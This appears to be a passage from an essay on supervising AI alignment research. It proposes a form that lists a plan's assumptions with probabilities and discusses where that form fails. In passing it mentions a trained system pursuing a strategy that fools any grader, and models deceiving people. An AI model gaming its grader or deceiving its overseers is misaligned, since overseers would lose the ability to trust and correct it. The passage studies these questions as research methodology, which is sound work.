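The two theorists' forms might list the same intended result, a very capable system that acts on its own, and the same assumption, that developers train it with rewards. Their plans would differ, because the first theorist's system tries to satisfy a grader and the second's acts on values that early rewards instilled.

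The supervisor can then take a case that the second plan supposedly avoids, such as a strategy that would fool any grader, and ask why the system wouldn't pursue it. The second theorist will point to the early rewards, and the supervisor can then raise Shah's worry that faulty rewards instil faulty values. The theorist might reply that small errors in early rewards don't matter much. This is an assumption about the systems, so it goes on the form with a probability, and people who don't favour the plan can add their own probabilities.

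It also suggests a project in which the student trains small models with rewards that contain known errors, varies how frequent and how systematic the errors are, and tests what the models pursue in new situations. If the models learn the intended goal despite fairly large errors, the second theorist's claim to have avoided most of the grading problem becomes more plausible. If even small systematic errors produce the wrong goal, much of the difficulty was still there. Small models might not behave like very capable ones, so the supervisor should ask both theorists beforehand whether either result would change their minds. If neither result would, the student needs a different experiment, or should accept that this disagreement can't yet guide a choice of project.

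### Where the form fails

A planner can list only the assumptions they have noticed. One participant in the later puzzle group expected to be surprised and gave each plan about a 50% chance, but the errors still came from completely unexpected sources. Asking a critic to list the assumptions separately would help, though a whole field can overlook the same assumption.

The form can also make a candid planner look worse than a careless one. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) lists about a dozen assumptions behind steering models by altering their internal activity, including that models learn roughly human concepts and that deceiving people at the first attempt is hard. If each of twelve assumptions had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 1.4%. But the plan may still work if some are false, and a rival plan that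 lists only two assumptions may depend on a dozen as well. A supervisor should therefore compare the forms only after critics have had a chance to add missing assumptions to both.

An empty entry is also ambiguous. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts how many research agendas address each of 13 supposed core problems. It finds 29 for goals that generalize badly and none for the worry that any plan able to prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand. The zero could mean that every agenda avoids needing such a plan, or that nobody knows how to start on the problem.

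The form works worst when a researcher suspects a difficulty but can't yet describe it, which is the situation behind Wentworth's objection to working only on concrete problems. They can't say what standard a solution must meet or what finding would remove the difficulty, so a strict supervisor would reject a claim that might be right. Instead, they could list several plans that seem to fail for the same reason and name a new plan they expect to fail that way too. Somebody else can then examine the new plan without being told what to look for. If that person finds a similar failure, the two of them can use it to start describing the difficulty. If that person finds a different failure or none, the suspicion is weaker, although the researcher may only have picked a bad example.
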